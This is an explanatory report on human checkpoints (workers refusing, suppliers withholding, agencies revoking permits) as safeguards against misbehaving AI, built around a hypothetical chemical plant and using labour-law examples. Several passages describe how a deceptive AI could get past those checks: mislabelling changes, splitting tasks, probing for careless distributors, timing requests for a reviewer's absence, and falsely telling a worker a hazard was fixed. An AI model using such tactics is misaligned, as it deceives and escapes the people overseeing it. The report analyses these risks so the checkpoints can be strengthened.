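# Human intervention points as a safeguard against misbehaving AI systems: refusing orders, withholding supplies and revoking permits

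## People between an AI's decision and its physical effect

A human intervention point is a step between an AI system's decision and its physical effect at which a person can stop or delay the action. For example, a warehouse worker can refuse when software tells her to load a truck, a wholesaler can decline an order that an AI placed, and an inspector can close the building. Each of them can interrupt an AI-directed action, meaning physical activity whose instructions come from an AI system, whether a person or a machine carries it out. Much of the work on AI safety tries to make the system itself behave. Intervention points matter when that fails, because a worker can leave a valve shut without knowing what happened inside the model.

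People still occupy these positions because AI systems cannot yet do without them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when that might change. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines self-sufficient AI as systems with enough robots, factories and power supply to maintain and expand themselves without human labour. She thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee, a journalist, puts the chance of this within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. He points to scattered jobs that a robot can do almost but not quite alone. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine for the last one per cent of the work. Lee accepts that, well before self-sufficiency, an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving orders through earpieces to people wearing cameras,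 but he doesn't think people would put up with it.

### One change at a chemical plant

Suppose an AI system manages a plant in the United States that makes a paint ingredient. The example is hypothetical, but the federal rules below are real. The AI reads the sensors, sets the temperatures, buys the raw materials and writes the staff's work orders. It calculates that switching solvents and running the reactor hotter would raise output by 10%, and it decides to do both.

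Part of this decision can take effect at once. The heaters take their settings from the software, so the AI can raise the reactor's temperature without anyone's help if it stays within a range that the plant's engineers approved long ago. An operator might notice and object afterwards. But somebody has to approve the solvent, sell it, deliver it and connect it.

Approval comes first. The federal safety rule for such plants, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the eCFR (the online US code of federal regulations), covers, with some exceptions, processes that involve 10,000 pounds or more of a flammable liquid. Before any change to the chemicals, technology or equipment, the employer's written procedures must address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, and the authorisation it needs. At the invented plant, a process engineer has to sign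 off on the change, and she can refuse. But the rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, so if the AI gives the new solvent that label, by mistake or dishonestly, the request may never reach her.

Next the AI orders 30,000 pounds of solvent from a distributor. A clerk at the plant may have to release the payment. At the distributor, a salesperson can screen the customer by checking who is ordering, what they are ordering and whether the stated use is plausible. The distributor can then ship the order, ask questions, stall or call the authorities. When the tanker arrives, the worker at the loading bay can still turn it away. The worker has good grounds to do so if the load would push the site over its maximum intended inventory, which the rule requires the employer to document.

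Fitters then receive work orders to drain a line, replace seals and weld a new connection. Welding on or near the process needs a hot work permit that records the fire precautions. The employer must inform and train the affected operators and maintenance workers before the restart. If the modification is big enough to alter the plant's safety documentation, a reviewer must also confirm, before any hazardous chemical goes in, that the equipment matches its design and that the training is complete. The change stops if a fitter refuses to do the work or a reviewer refuses to sign.

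Once the reactor is running, the control-room operator can shut it down, because the rule requires the employer to assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. A 2024 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulation, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Employee participation* (2024), more explicitly entitles the qualified operator in charge of a unit to shut down a process, partly or completely, because of the potential for a catastrophic release. Other knowledgeable employees may recommend a shutdown, and staff may report unaddressed hazards to the EPA, anonymously if they wish. The agency that issued the plant's operating permit can also suspend it, and then nobody may lawfully run the reactor, whatever the AI instructs.

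### Refusal, withholding and revocation

The people in the example hold three different powers. Refusal is a worker, soldier or official declining to carry out an instruction. Withholding is a supplier declining, delaying or reporting an order for goods, services, power or computing. Revocation is an authority suspending or cancelling the legal permission an activity needs. At the paint-ingredient plant they look roughly like this:

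| Power | Who holds it | What it reaches | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Engineer, fitter, loading-bay worker, control-room operator | One task, or a whole unit if the operator may shut it down | Seconds to hours |
| Withholding | Solvent distributor, haulier, electricity company, computing provider | Whatever the plant does not already have in stock | At once for power and computing; for materials, when stocks run out |
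| Revocation | Environmental or safety agency | Everything the permit covers | Usually days to months |

There is a tradeoff between speed and reach. The fitter can stop immediately, but he controls only his own work, and the AI can assign the job to someone else on the next shift. His refusal is less effective if the plant can easily replace him with another person, another firm or a machine. The plant can't replace the permitting agency, but the agency is slow, and suspending a permit stops the work only if someone at the site obeys the order or someone outside enforces it.

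Rules for waste incinerators show that stopping a machine can be slow even where the law requires a human operator. The eCFR's *What if all the qualified operators are temporarily not accessible?* requires a qualified operator to be accessible whenever one class of batch incinerator is running. For sewage sludge incinerators, a similar rule, reproduced on CustomsMobile, lets an owner who has lost access to qualified operators ask the EPA for permission to keep running. If the EPA refuses, the incinerator may still run for another 30 days. That delay is reasonable for a town that needs to dispose of its sludge, but it would be far too long if the machine were doing deliberate harm.

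### What the person at the check can see

An AI system can misbehave because it pursues goals nobody gave it, because it makes an error, or because it serves a person with harmful aims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), makes much the same distinctions based on who intends the harm. Misalignment is the AI knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend, and misuse is a user instructing the AI to cause harm. A mistake is harm that the AI did not foresee, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. The paper separates these cases because they need different remedies. The warning signs for the engineer, the distributor and the fitter also differ.

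Errors are the easiest to catch. If the AI has misjudged how the new solvent reacts with the old seals, the mistake is visible in the technical justification that the engineer reads, and the AI has no reason to hide it when she asks. Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to be much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, since ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already helps prevent such harm.

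An AI with goals of its own knows what would alarm the engineer. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny although the system knows they are wrong. At the plant, the change request would then look faultless. Any remaining clues would be mismatches between the paperwork and what physically happens, such as more solvent arriving than the reactor consumes, or a job split among crews so that no one sees the whole of it. In this case, the people at the checks have the advantage that the plant's owner is on their side. A worker who calls the head office about the request may be told, truthfully, that nobody wants it.

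That phone call makes things worse if the owner himself intends harm. Suppose he means to divert the solvent to an illegal drug laboratory. His instructions are coherent, his authorisation is genuine, and he will confirm both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that in misuse the system may function "exactly as designed" while human intent creates the risk. The evidence of harm lies in the order's purpose, which outsiders such as the distributor or an inspector may be freer to question than employees whose wages he pays. Better-behaved AI does not remove this problem. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making AI follow its developers' goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they also hold that this trade-off is not inevitable. Where the trade-off exists, making AI more obedient means that preventing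 misuse depends more on people who can refuse.

A misaligned AI might also recruit a malicious person to help it, as Shah and colleagues note. The distributor would then be dealing with a real customer who has a real company and a plausible story.

### Approving, watching and signing off

A human is in the loop when an action cannot proceed until a person approves or performs a step, as when an engineer must sign a change request. A control-room operator who watches the screens and may intervene is usually said to be on the loop, and the action goes ahead unless the operator stops it. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* add a third arrangement, human-in-command, in which people decide whether and when to use the system.

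The term "human in the loop" is used in different ways. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) apply it to anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, including supervisors who can step in. They deliberately don't require that the person be effective, because lawmakers often insert people who are not. As an example, they cite sixteen crashes identified by US safety regulators in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control back less than one second before impact, leaving the driver formally in charge but able to do almost nothing.

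Oversight is nominal when a human step exists on paper but the people involved lack the time, information or authority to change the outcome. Tesla's drivers lacked time. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a British case where authority was lacking. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received grades below their teachers' predictions. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

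People with the time and authority to intervene may still defer to the AI. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience. The EDPS also describes police in Durham who had the final say over custody but frequently followed a risk-scoring tool. Some scholars call this pattern quasi-automation. After a few hundred sound requests from the AI, the engineer at the plant could also start approving them out of habit, and her signature would no longer be a safeguard.

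The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests fairly mundane remedies. It asks whether reviewers have a maximum workload per shift and no other duties while reviewing, whether managers plant anomalies to test their attention, and whether reviewers have formal "stop-the-line" authority that they can use without reprisal. The EDPS wrote it for decisions about individuals, such as disciplinary proceedings, but the questions need little change to apply to a chemical plant. The checklist also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in production.

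### Checks built for human wrongdoers and human carelessness

Hardly any of the checks at the plant exist because of AI. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* in 1992 to protect employees from chemical accidents. Permits restrain owners who pollute, and a distributor screens customers to avoid supplying criminals. These checks restrain an AI only as a side effect, because it needs the same signatures and deliveries as a human manager. Crootof and colleagues find that, across the law, rules that keep people in automated processes often do so inadvertently. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, for instance, assumes that a vehicle has a driver.

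Although they restrain an AI only as a side effect, the distributor's questions work without new legislation, even if she doesn't know that software placed the order. But a rule written for one purpose can fit another badly. The process safety rule, for example, does not apply to normally unoccupied remote facilities, which staff visit only occasionally and which are far from other buildings and people. This exemption makes sense for protecting workers but is close to backwards for restraining an AI, because these sites have the fewest people who could refuse.

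Legislators and agencies can also weaken such a check for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. In February 2026 the EPA proposed, in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), to cut back its 2024 regulation, including the part on employee participation. Law firms read the proposal differently. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* says it would rescind the stop-work and anonymous reporting requirements, while Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) says it would only limit the paperwork for stop-work authority and end the required channel for reporting to the EPA. The EPA cites duplication, unnecessary burden and a lack of specific data showing that the requirements reduce accidents. Those are proper grounds for judging an accident rule, but they don't account for any value the operator's stop-work authority may have as a check on an AI.

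*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this point about whole societies. It distinguishes explicit human control, which people exercise on purpose by voting, boycotting or choosing what to buy, from implicit control, which they have because economies and states need human labour and thought to function. A government needs enough willing officials, who apply the law with some discretion, and enough willing members of the security forces, who can question or refuse orders. Nobody designed this implicit control as a safeguard, and the paper suggests that its significance is hard to recognise because no one has ever seen a society without it. At the plant, suspending the permit is explicit control, while the AI's need for a fitter to weld the pipe gives people implicit control. On the paper's argument, that implicit control lasts only until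 a machine can do the welding.

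## When a refusal stops an action and when it does not

The fitter at the paint-ingredient plant can stop the modification by declining to weld the pipe. Usually he will have no reason to decline, because the work order looks like any other. If something does bother him, he may decide it is harmless, or keep quiet because he needs the job, or refuse, in which case a contractor may do the weld the next morning. He stops a harmful plan only if he notices something wrong, judges it harmful, acts on that judgement, and cannot be bypassed.

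Latané and Darley's well-known model in social psychology, which describes how a witness comes to help in an emergency, covers the first three conditions. *Empowering bystanders* (2026), a paper about bullying in universities, restates the model's five steps. The witness has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, accept responsibility, choose a way to help and then carry it out. The process can fail at any step. If other people look calm, for example, the event seems harmless, and in a group each person may assume that somebody else will step in. The model has no counterpart to the fourth condition, because a bystander who helps is not replaced by someone else.

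### The arithmetic of one check

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that, faced with a harmful plan, a worker has a 50 per cent chance of noticing that something is wrong. If he notices, the chance that he judges it harmful is 60 per cent. If he judges it harmful, the chance that he acts is 50 per cent, and if he acts, the chance that nobody can bypass him is 80 per cent. The chance that he stops the plan is the product:

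0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12

So the check stops only 12 per cent of harmful plans, even though each of the four chances is at least even. Because the chances multiply, improving the lowest ones helps most. A worker who always noticed harmful plans would stop 24 per cent of them, while one whom nobody could bypass would stop only 15 per cent. If any of the chances is zero, the check stops nothing, as when an employer can replace a brave and well-informed worker within the hour.

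Surveys give a rough idea of how often people act, but their results differ. *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, an analysis by Wetherell and Pendell for the pollster Gallup, found that 40 per cent of employees who knew of unethical behaviour reported it, even though employees overwhelmingly say in advance that they would. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI, 2023) found that 72 per cent of employees who observed misconduct reported it. Replacing the invented 50 per cent with these figures gives results of about 10 and 17 per cent respectively. Both surveys measured reporting, however, and workers may be more or less willing to refuse an instruction than to report it.

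### Several checks on the same plan

The plan at the plant has to get past several people. Suppose the engineer, the distributor and the loading-bay worker each stop 12 per cent of harmful plans, and their failures are independent, so if one misses a problem, the others are no more likely to miss it. A harmful plan then gets past all three with probability 0.88³, or about 0.68, so together they stop about 32 per cent of harmful plans. Stopping 90 per cent would take about eighteen such checks.

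If all three share one blind spot, they catch the same plans, so together they stop 12 per cent, the same as one of them alone.

Real checks probably fall in between. Suppose that half of all harmful plans come with paperwork so good that nobody at any check would question it, and that each check stops 24 per cent of the rest. Each check alone still stops 12 per cent of all harmful plans, but three together stop 28 per cent, ten stop 47 per cent, and no number can stop more than 50 per cent.

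Backup equipment has the same problem. Jones (2025) points out in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, that redundancy cannot reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of a failure that disables every unit at once. Where such common causes are significant and failures are fairly rare, adding more than two or three identical units usually helps little. Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, and avoiding shared control, power or location. According to Jones, common causes typically account for a tenth of equipment failures, but the share could easily be higher among people who all read the same form.

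*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a randomised trial, measured how much a second person adds when nurses check medicines. In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave simulated doses in which the researchers had planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3 per cent of the errors, and pairs who each made a separate check caught 77.7 per cent. If the two nurses' failures had been independent, pairs would have caught about 89 per cent, so the second check produced only about half the expected gain. Experienced nurses improved from 63.2 per cent alone to 82.5 per cent in pairs, but nurses with less than five years' experience did not improve. These less experienced nurses caught 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker of a pair, which suggests that some of them relax when they know a colleague will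 also check.

Those nurses were at least trying to check separately. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses at a children's hospital give 3,563 doses that required a double-check. Only 1 per cent of the doses were checked independently, and in 92.5 per cent of cases the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse work directly from the original order before looking at the first nurse's verification. Similarly, a loading-bay worker at the plant would compare the tanker's load with the site's own inventory limit instead of a delivery note that the AI wrote.

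Several careful people can be fooled by the same false document. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes an undercover test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress. Its investigators sent a forged licence to two vendors of radioactive material, and both agreed to sell, though the investigators refused delivery. The vendors were separate businesses, but both trusted the same kind of document, and no rule required them to confirm it with the authority that had supposedly issued it. By March 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not adopted such a rule.

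Shared software can cause the same problem. If ten distributors screen customers with the same program and it accepts a fake company profile for one of them, it will probably accept that profile for all ten. Adding a distributor who phones the company's supposed landlord helps more than adding an eleventh who uses the same program.

### Plans in which every step looks ordinary

Checks can also fail together when all the documents are genuine, if a plan has been divided into jobs that each look harmless to the person doing them. This is called task splitting. One crew drains a line, another replaces the seals and a third makes the weld. Each crew has done its job many times, and the purpose becomes visible only when someone puts the jobs together. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes an online marketplace where AI agents hire people and the workers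 see a task description but not the objective behind it.

Splitting a job among more people adds people who could refuse, but whether this makes the plan easier to stop depends on how much each of them can still see. The worker in the model stops 12 per cent of harmful plans. If his job is divided among ten people, each with a 2 per cent chance of noticing a problem instead of 50 per cent, and the other three chances stay the same, the ten together stop just under 5 per cent of harmful plans. In this example, splitting the job helps the planner once each person's chance of noticing falls below about 5 per cent.

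A buyer can split quantities as well as jobs, so that each vendor sees only a small order. GAO warned that a buyer might combine purchases from several vendors into a more dangerous amount, which would have faced stricter controls as a single order.

Splitting the work does leave more records, though, and someone may be able to read them together. At the plant, this could be the clerk who pays every invoice or an inspector who asks for all of the month's work orders. The problem can also arise when the AI isn't deceptive. Large organisations already divide work this way for efficiency, so a mistaken plan can pass through ten people without any of them seeing enough of it to object.

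### People the plan needs and people it can replace

In practice, a person's chance of being bypassed depends largely on how many other people could do the same job, although this report has so far treated it as a single number.

Suppose a plan needs twenty particular workers, and each independently refuses with probability 0.1. The chance that all of them comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so even fairly obedient workers stop the plan about 88 per cent of the time. Now suppose the plan needs only one willing person and 29 are available, the median number of applications per listing that Mehta and Deshkumar found. Even if each refuses with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95 per cent.

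| Arrangement | Each person refuses with probability | Plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 posts, one candidate for each | 0.1 | 12% |
| 20 posts, two candidates for each | 0.1 | 82% |
| 1 post, 29 candidates | 0.9 | 95% |

The middle row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on refusals. The workers are as willing to refuse as those in the top row, but each post has one substitute. A post stays empty only if both candidates refuse, which happens 1 per cent of the time, so the plan usually goes ahead. If a machine could fill any of the posts, every post would have a substitute that never refuses.

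Replaceable workers must be far more willing to refuse than indispensable ones to have the same chance of stopping a plan. The 29 candidates have an even chance only if each would refuse with a probability of nearly 98 per cent, while the twenty indispensable workers need a probability of only 3.4 per cent each. The invented refusal rate of 0.9 may also be too high for the 29, since people who apply for a job have already shown some interest in doing it.

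The formula for the 29 candidates comes from a different problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an irreversible step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each independently estimates whether the step would do good, and acts if they think it would. If each has probability *p* of wrongly thinking that a harmful step is good, the probability that at least one of *N* people takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In one of the paper's examples, each person is wrong about 16 per cent of the time, and with four people the chance that somebody acts is about half. Nobody has to be reckless or corrupt for this to happen, and an honest person who misreads the situation is as useful to the AI as an accomplice.

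Bostrom and colleagues note that the same problem arises in reverse when any one person can block a plan, as when a permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. This is a drawback of making people indispensable. If each of the twenty workers mistakenly refuses harmless work 10 per cent of the time, together they stop 88 per cent of it too.

### Choosing the weakest route

Suppose three distributors sell the solvent, and their chances of stopping a harmful order are 60, 30 and 5 per cent. A buyer who picks one at random fails about 32 per cent of the time, but one who knows which distributor is careless can order there and fail only 5 per cent of the time. Improving the best distributor from 60 to 90 per cent raises the average by ten points but does not change the informed buyer's chances.

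Even an ignorant buyer can usually succeed if a refusal has no further consequences. It can try all three distributors in turn, and if they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is less than 1 per cent. The buyer is less likely to succeed if the first distributor to refuse also warns the other two or calls the police.

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point with a set of walls of which only the highest matters. The comparison helps explain the difference between adding a route and adding a check. Rival distributors are like stretches of the single wall, since the buyer can cross wherever it is lowest. The distributor, the loading-bay worker and the fitter are more like walls one behind another, since the plan has to get past them all. A strong check can make up for a weak one only when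 the plan has to pass both.

Nuclear security planners reach the same conclusion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises "balanced protection", meaning that an adversary should face comparably effective measures whichever route it takes. It also recommends placing several measures in sequence, ideally ones that require different tactics to defeat.

But human criminals do not always find the weak point. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review by a British centre for security research, found signs that crime had moved elsewhere or changed form in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for this. Of the 33 studies that looked for benefits beyond the targeted places or times, 30 found them. Many of the studies were not designed well enough to establish the cause, but their results suggest that blocking one route does more than send offenders down another.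 Burglars have limited time and local knowledge. An AI that can write to every distributor in the country in an afternoon is less constrained, so these results probably understate the risk that it would find another route. The review also describes a case at the port of Rotterdam in which employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after security was tightened. Some got around security checks or provided access cards.

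### Why a delay can be worth having

In the model, a refusal has no value if someone later overcomes it. This is too pessimistic. If the fitter refuses on Friday and the contractor can't come until Monday, other people have the weekend to find out what is going on.

But they have to know there is something to find out. IAEA guidance assumes that an adversary can eventually defeat every barrier, and treats delay as a way of giving guards time to arrive. Only delay after the first detection helps them. A presentation by Sandia (2024), a US national laboratory, says the response force must be able to reach the target in less time than the adversary still needs. At the plant, suppose an inspector needs 48 hours to arrive and the replacement fitter needs 72. If the first fitter calls the inspector when he refuses, the inspector arrives a day before the replacement. If he just goes home, no inspector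 is on the way, and the delay over the weekend does little to stop the work.

A delay can also help without anyone stepping in, at least when a person is behind the plan. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) estimates that US laws requiring buyers to wait before receiving a handgun cut gun homicides by roughly 17 per cent. The estimate is based on changes in state policy since 1970 and a temporary federal waiting period imposed in 1994. Waiting periods are meant to let buyers cool off, and a plant owner who wants revenge on a competitor might cool off too. An AI with goals of its own has no obvious reason to, so a delay would mainly help by giving other people time to step in. If an AI has made an error, a few extra days of sensor readings may expose it.

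### Where the model breaks down

Nobody knows the real probabilities. The hospital trial measured how often nurses catch errors, but they were checking for particular kinds of mistake, and nobody was trying to keep them from noticing. The chance that a distributor sees through a story written to deceive her could be far lower, and a figure from one industry may be useless in another.

People also influence one another, which makes the multiplication unreliable. In Varian's analysis, when only the strongest effort counts, one person has a reason to do all the work and the others free-ride, as the less experienced nurses seem to have done. An engineer who knows that a reviewer will look at the change after her may read it less carefully. Influence could also make people more careful. A fitter who hears that the loading-bay worker turned away a tanker has a reason to recheck his own work order,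 so three people who talk to one another might stop more plans than three who don't.

The most serious limit is that an opponent can adapt. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to treating an attacker's choices like equipment failures, with fixed probabilities. In their example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Under the fixed probabilities, concentrating on B looks best. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, he will switch to A the 40 per cent of the time that it would not. Protecting lightly against both then saves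 an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for concentrating on B.

An AI buying solvent could do this kind of research with little effort by sending polite enquiries to every distributor and noting which ones ask what the solvent is for. Brown and Cox recommend that the defender consider the whole range of probabilities the attacker might act on and choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. This matters less for an AI that is only mistaken, because it will meet careful and careless distributors more or less by chance rather than seeking out the careless ones.

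Brown and Cox also point out that the success rate depends on the attacker's patience, since a patient attacker acts only when the odds are good. A hostile AI at the plant could delay its change request until the sceptical engineer goes on holiday, so her record of refusals would be a poor guide to what happens that week.

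## Workers who refuse orders

The fitter at the paint-ingredient plant may not act on a suspicion if his employer can punish him for it. Safety law and military law both give some people a right, or even a duty, to refuse. How well this protects them depends on what they have to prove and who bears the losses until the dispute is settled.

### The American right to refuse dangerous work

An American employee who thinks a job is unsafe usually has to do it anyway or accept the consequences. Under a federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw, employees have no general right "to walk off the job because of potential unsafe conditions at the workplace". The rationale is that employers will normally correct a hazard once somebody points it out, and that inspectors can deal with those who don't.

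There is a narrow exception for dangerous work. *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, a guide from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), lists four conditions, all of which must be met. The worker must genuinely believe that the danger is imminent. A reasonable person would have to agree that the danger of death or serious injury is real. There must be too little time to get an inspection. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to remove the danger, without success. He should then say that he won't do the job until the hazard is fixed, and stay on site until the employer orders him to leave. Leaving the workplace to file a complaint is risky, because nothing in the rule authorises it, as OSHA (1983) told one worker.

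If an employer punishes a worker for refusing an order, the worker has 30 days to complain. Enforcement then rests with the Secretary of Labor, as the National Law Review points out, so the worker depends on the government to take up his case.

The leading case began at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Marion, Ohio. A wire-mesh screen hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell from overhead conveyors, and maintenance workers sometimes had to step on it. Several fell partly through. On 28 June 1974 one fell to his death. Two colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to the maintenance superintendent and then asked the plant's safety director for OSHA's phone number. He gave it to them, but told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing. The following night their foreman walked on part of the frame and told them to work on a section of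 the old screen. They refused. The company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

The Secretary of Labor sued. The trial court agreed that the danger was real and that the men had no reasonable alternative, but it held that the regulation protecting them was invalid. An appeals court disagreed, and in 1980 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation. The dispute, over six hours' pay and two reprimands, took more than five years to settle.

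The regulation gives a worker few rights, according to the Supreme Court's opinion (also on FindLaw). He can keep himself out of danger, but he can't order the employer to correct the hazard or clear other people away from it. The employer doesn't have to pay him for work he declines to do. If a court later decides that he acted unreasonably or in bad faith, he may lose his job.

In the earlier model, this right makes a worker more likely to act but does not stop the employer from bypassing him. Suppose it raises the fitter's chance of acting from 50 to 75 per cent. With the other invented numbers unchanged, he stops 18 per cent of harmful plans instead of 12. But he stops only 4.5 per cent if his foreman can hand the job to another fitter four times out of five.

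### Stopping the job for everyone

Article 13 of the International Labour Organisation's *Occupational Safety and Health Convention* (1981) is somewhat more generous. It protects workers from "undue consequences" if they leave a work situation that they have reasonable justification to believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. They don't have to show that an inspector would have come too late. Article 19 requires a worker to report the danger to his supervisor at once, and the employer cannot require workers to return to a continuing danger before dealing with it. Because this rule covers workers in general, one person's report could in principle keep a whole crew away.

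The treaty covers public and private employees, although a country that ratifies it may exclude industries with special problems, such as fishing. It binds only countries that have ratified it, and the United States hasn't. It leaves the details of protection to "national conditions and practice", so workers still need national laws that specify what employers may not do.

The Government of Sweden's *Work Environment Act* (1977) requires every workplace with five or more regular employees to have a colleague serve as safety representative. A local union that has a collective agreement with the employer appoints the representative, or the employees do if there is no such union. The representative may order everyone to stop a task if it puts an employee's life or health in immediate and serious danger and the employer won't fix the problem at once. The threshold for stopping work is lower for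 people who work alone.

According to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's guidance *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, an employer who accepts the stop fixes the problem, and work resumes once the representative agrees that it is safe. An employer who disagrees has to call the authority, which normally inspects the same day or the next. The authority then prohibits the work or lets it restart. Either side can appeal.

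When a Swedish safety representative stops a task, the employer has to persuade an official before the work can continue. Finding another worker doesn't help, because the stop applies to the task. Whirlpool, by contrast, could send two men home and look for others. The Swedish representative is not liable for any loss the stop causes, and an employer who obstructs her or gives her worse conditions because of her role has to pay damages.

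The Act also makes it more likely that somebody notices a problem. Representatives take part in planning new work processes and the use of hazardous substances. Employers must notify them of changes that affect safety, and representatives are entitled to the documents they need. If the paint-ingredient plant were in Sweden, the representative could ask to see the solvent change, the work orders and the new temperature settings together. That would give them a chance to recognize the plan even if an AI had split it into harmless-looking jobs.

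Contested stops are fairly rare. Arbetsmiljöverket received 112 of them in 2025, up from 76 in 2024 and the most in the five years it reports. Care and social services accounted for 36 and education for 19. The most common reasons were threats or violence, and problems with the indoor environment. The authority made only 51 inspections in these cases, partly because it can often get the two sides to agree first. Representatives more often use a slower procedure in which the work usually goes on. In 2025 they asked the authority 469 times to consider a safety measure that they had failed to get from their employer.

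These numbers leave out every stop that an employer accepted, since nobody has to report those. They could mean that employers usually give in, that representatives seldom face immediate danger, or that representatives hesitate to use the power. Recruiting representatives is also a problem. In 2023 the Swedish government asked the authority to find out what puts people off the role and how to attract more candidates (Arbetsmiljöverket, 2024).

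### When the danger is to somebody else

Safety law developed to protect people at work, so a worker may have no right to refuse an order that he sees will hurt someone outside the workplace. In the United States, his protection depends heavily on his industry, as a comparison in OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* shows.

| Rule | Who may refuse or stop work | Whose danger counts |
|---|---|---|
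| US general safety law | Employee | The employee's own |
| ILO Convention, Article 13 | Worker | The worker's own |
| Swedish Work Environment Act | Safety representative | Any employee's, including temporary staff |
| US seamen's law | Seaman | The seaman's, other seamen's or the public's |
| US trucking law | Driver of a commercial vehicle | The driver's or the public's, if the vehicle is unsafe or insecure |

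The trucking law also protects a driver who refuses to break a federal safety, health or security rule, and rail and transit workers have similar protection. Several other statutes that OSHA enforces also protect employees who refuse a task they reasonably believe would violate that statute.

At the paint-ingredient plant, the fitter has a fairly strong legal case for refusing to weld if the solvent could ignite while he works. If the new process would instead release a toxic gas over a nearby school after he has gone home, the general safety law doesn't cover his refusal, because he is not the one in danger. It also doesn't protect him if he refuses because he suspects that the owner means to sell the solvent to a drug laboratory. The tanker driver may refuse to drive with bad brakes, but the trucking law's rule on unsafe vehicles doesn't cover refusing to deliver a load to a criminal in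 a safe tanker. Courts in many American states let employees sue if an employer fires them for refusing to commit a crime, but this helps only those who know enough about the plan to show that it was criminal.

The requirement of imminent danger creates another gap, because a plan can unfold over months without ever causing an emergency that would justify refusing an order. A patient AI with goals of its own could take advantage of this. The same gap applies to an AI's slow errors, such as letting a pipe corrode, which would not pose an imminent danger until quite late.

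The American procedure also assumes that the worker has an employer to talk to. Suppose the fitter reports the hazard through the plant's messaging system and the AI falsely replies that an engineer has already fixed it. He has asked for a fix and appears to have got one. If he still refuses to work, he has to explain why a reasonable person would disbelieve the message. A rule that let him pause the work until he had spoken to a human manager would solve this problem, unless the manager was part of the plan.

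LO, Sweden's largest trade union confederation, asks in *Ingen ska dö av jobbet* (2024) for wider powers to halt work when there is a risk to life and health, wherever in the business it arises. A right to refuse that also covered risks to the public would fill more of the gap. Employers would probably object, in some cases rightly, that employees can't judge distant harms as well as they can judge a loose screen under their feet.

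### Soldiers and unlawful orders

Military law comes closer to covering outsiders, because it focuses on what the order would do to other people. A soldier generally can't refuse an order on the grounds that it endangers him. Even Sweden, which applies its Work Environment Act to the armed forces in peacetime, makes an exception to safety representatives' right to interrupt exercises, according to Arbetsmiljöverket's *Arbetsmiljölagen* (2018).

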